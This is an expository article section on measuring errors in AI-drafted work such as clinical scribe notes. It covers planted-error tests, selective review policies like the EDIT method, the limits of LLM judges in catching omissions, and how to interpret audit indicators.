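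Planting errors works best when they are rare and reviewers don't know they are being tested. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, raising the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

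The laboratory also differed from the clinic in other ways, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital that tested its doctors on notes that were half faulty would probably overestimate how many errors they catch in ordinary work.

The earlier formula gives the draft error rate from the catch rate and an audit of delivered output. If correctors add no errors, e = D / (1 − k). But when the catch rate is high, a small mistake in estimating it changes the result a lot. If 1 percent of delivered outputs contain an error, a catch rate of 90 percent implies that 10 percent of drafts were faulty, and a catch rate of 95 percent implies 20 percent. These are the March and April figures for the team with 1,000 drafts. The team would have to plant more than 400 errors in each month to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference in catch rate, far more than the drafts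 already contained. Planting errors is therefore better for finding which errors people miss than for tracking draft quality.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples from research papers, such as changing "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up" in one place while leaving the right figure elsewhere. Omissions are harder to plant because notes repeat facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the scribe audit, the researchers tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note. Only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally.

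A planted error that nobody catches could hurt a patient in live care. Evans and colleagues avoided this by using fictitious names and patient numbers and blocking the cases from official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was planted when they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. The hospital's ethics board had approved the study, and the radiologists had agreed to take part without knowing which cases were tests.

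Planting errors is harder with AI scribes, because the doctor has just met the patient and would recognize a fictitious one. Planting a wrong dose in a real patient's draft would be dangerous, because even if the software were set to refuse the note until the doctor removed the error, that safeguard could fail and let the wrong dose into the record. A hospital would do better to use simulated visits or copies of old drafts outside the live record, though doctors may be more careful when they know it is a test. The risk is much lower for a moderation team that plants posts only moderators can see, or a software team that plants a bug in code nobody can merge.

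### Choosing which drafts to check

An organization that can't check every draft may send only the most suspicious ones to a reviewer. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, work out how to choose them. They assume that an *editor*, either a person or a stronger AI system, confirms or changes an AI response.

For a response z, let η(z) be the *edit probability*, the chance that the editor would change it, and let c(z) be the cost of checking it. The researchers prove that the best policy sends a response to the editor when

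η(z) > α + β × c(z)

Here α is a minimum probability that applies to every response, and β raises the threshold for responses that take longer to check. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.02 per minute. A response that takes 5 minutes to check needs an edit probability above 0.3, and one that takes 20 minutes needs a probability above 0.6. If the budget is large enough, β is zero and checking time doesn't affect the threshold.

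The policy can go wrong in two ways. The *Type I error* is the share of checked responses that the editor confirms unchanged. The *Type II error* is the share of skipped responses that the editor would have changed. The best policy minimizes the Type II error while keeping the Type I error and the total cost within set limits.

Nobody knows the true edit probabilities in advance, so the researchers built a program, EDIT, to estimate them. Its main version uses a small language model to represent each response and learns from the editor's decisions. When the editor confirms too many responses in a batch, EDIT raises α for the next batch.

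The researchers tested EDIT on answers by the language model Llama 3.3 to questions from four benchmarks. The answers arrived in 250 batches of ten, with at most five checks per batch. For comparison, they asked Llama to pick the answers most in need of correction. The shares of answers checked, shown in this table, follow from the published results.

| Benchmark | EDIT: answers checked | EDIT: needed edits found | Llama: answers checked | Llama: needed edits found |
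|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 44% | 78% | 38% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional questions) | 50% | 70% | 24% | 24% |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 31% | 41% | 17% | 22% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50% | 64% | 31% | 31% |

EDIT found more of the needed edits partly because it checked more answers. But its choices were also better than random on all four benchmarks, while Llama's were no better than random on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. EDIT still missed 22 to 59 percent of the needed edits.

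These results may not carry over to clinic notes or news stories. The researchers counted an answer as needing an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark. A person who judged 200 of the answers agreed with these labels 96.5 percent of the time, but nobody edited ordinary drafts, where many changes are a matter of taste.

Mirrokni and colleagues could count the missed edits only because every benchmark question came with an answer. In real use, nobody checks the skipped responses, so nobody learns which were wrong. EDIT guarantees that the average Type I error ends up close to or below the chosen limit. This guarantee holds even if EDIT's probability estimates are random numbers, so it offers no protection against missed errors.

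The checked responses also give a poor estimate of the draft error rate, because the program selected them as likely to be wrong. On MMLU-Pro, 66 percent of the answers EDIT selected needed an edit, compared with 47 percent of all answers. To measure how many errors the program misses, an organization also has to check a random sample of the responses it skipped. If reviewers checked 100 of the 1,250 answers that EDIT skipped on MMLU-Pro and found 28 wrong, they could estimate that it had missed about 350 wrong answers, close to the actual number of 346.

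### Whether an AI judge can do the audit

A blind audit would be much faster if another AI model could score the drafts. In *Artificial Authority*, an AI judge took 22 seconds per summary instead of 10 minutes, and its ratings agreed well with clinicians' ratings (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* likewise found that an AI judge's ratings of answers to patients' questions about surgery closely matched physicians' ratings. But a judge that rates quality well on average may still miss particular errors.

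Omissions seem to be especially difficult for AI judges to detect. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The judges gave the faulty note the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers did not let these judges reason at length before answering, so the results may understate what current models can do.

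The judge worked better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. With a single request to the model, this method flagged 36.9 percent of the notes that had an omission and 6.2 percent of the complete ones.

Suppose an organization used that judge to track omissions in 1,000 notes a month.

| | 100 notes with an omission | 200 notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|
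| Faulty notes flagged | 37 | 74 |
| Complete notes flagged | 56 | 50 |
| Total flagged | 93 (9.3%) | 124 (12.4%) |

The first result, 9.3 percent, happens to be close to the true rate of 10 percent, but most of the flags are wrong. When the true rate doubles, the share of notes flagged rises by only a third. The judges may also perform differently on real notes, since Fox and colleagues found that the judges' thresholds did not transfer from their test notes to scribes' actual output.

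AI judges need the source as well as the draft. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested six AI judges on 416 records of AI agents' work with planted clinical errors. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer wrongly flagged 56 percent of the correct records, and they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Showing them the clinical evidence made them significantly more reliable.

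The choice of model matters too. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared the judgments of six AI models with those of clinical experts on German hospital texts. The AI judges found between 13 and 90 percent of the harmful errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and instructions. The judge that found 90 percent also agreed least with the experts overall. When comparing two discharge summaries, the judges tended to favor AI-written ones over human-written ones, which would be a serious problem for anyone using them to compare a draft with its corrected version. Pakull and colleagues conclude that AI judges are not a safe substitute for experts in this work.

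An AI judge may also miss the same errors as the system it is checking. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model compare two revisions of a faulty answer, only one of which had fixed the fault. The model chose the right one 87.7 percent of the time when it could fix that fault without help, but 72.2 percent of the time when it could not. In real conversations, another judge chose the corrected answer only 34 to 54 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker, because an AI model had also labeled which answers were corrected, and its labels often differed from a human annotator's.

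The instructions given to an AI judge can distort its count of errors. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-4o how many errors to expect raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.81 to almost 1, but its score for identifying the errors barely changed (0.36 to 0.38). An organization should therefore not tell an AI judge how many errors last month's audit found.

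On this evidence, an AI judge can't replace human reviewers, but it can help them choose which notes to check. They could check random samples of both flagged and unflagged notes, then use the omission rate in each sample to estimate the total. If 60 percent of those sampled from the 124 flagged notes and 14 percent of those sampled from the 876 unflagged notes had an omission, the estimate would be about 200 notes with omissions. With a judge this weak, checking 200 notes this way gives an estimate hardly more precise than checking 200 chosen at random from all 1,000, though a better judge would save more work.

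### Reading the indicators beside a draft audit

A sampled draft error rate makes the other indicators much easier to interpret. This table uses the earlier example of the team that checks 1,000 drafts a month. We assume that the team rejects each draft it finds faulty, makes the same small correction for each error and edits nothing for style, so the override rate and edit distance rise and fall with the number of fixes.

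| | March | Worse drafts, more correction | Same drafts, half of them checked | Better drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate | 10% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Errors fixed | 90 | 190 | 45 | 45 |
| Override rate | 9% | 19% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Checking and fixing time (minutes) | 2,450 | 3,450 | 1,225 | 2,225 |
| Delivered error rate | 1% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

In the second column of figures, delivered errors stay flat while edits and time rise, because the drafts have become worse and the team is making up for it. Without the draft audit, a manager could reasonably suspect that the team had become fussier about style. That explanation, or a new editor with different habits, would be more likely if the audit had still found errors in 10 percent of drafts. A draft error rate of 20 percent is a reason to complain to the vendor and to make sure the team has enough time.

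The team now checks only every second draft, and overrides, edits and time spent have all fallen by half. The draft audit shows that the error rate in drafts hasn't changed, but a manager who saw only the other measures might think the tool had improved. A good audit of delivered work would find the additional errors. If the delivered error rate had stayed at 1 percent, the team might be correcting drafts in another program, or in a real office people might have stopped making changes for style. Comparing the sampled drafts with their final versions would show whether the errors were still being fixed.

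When edits and draft errors both fall, the number of fixes and the override rate are the same as in the previous case, but the drafts have improved. Before giving the vendor all the credit, the manager should check whether people have stopped using the tool for difficult cases or have found ways to help it. Usage counts and short questions about workarounds would help.

### Following errors after delivery

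A wrong dose adds the same amount to an error rate whether a pharmacist notices it that afternoon or ten later notes repeat it. Sorin and Klang therefore argue that studies should follow information from the visit into the signed note and the later records that draw on it. At each stage, researchers would check whether the information was complete and correct, whether anyone had corrected it, and whether it had affected care. For example, if a note omits a patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it.

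The letter presents no data to support this idea, but a hospital could test it with the results of a blind audit. Reviewers could search patients' later records for the errors that remained in signed notes, to learn which kinds spread and which ones other staff usually stop. The study would have to be retrospective, because a reviewer who finds a wrong dose in a current record has to get it corrected.

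Harm is too rare to serve as an early warning. If ten errors a month get past the team and one in a hundred of those hurts someone, the organization will see about one case every ten months. Its drafts could become twice as bad in a year without any recorded harm. A study of harm will also miss any mistake that a pharmacist or another colleague corrects without recording it.
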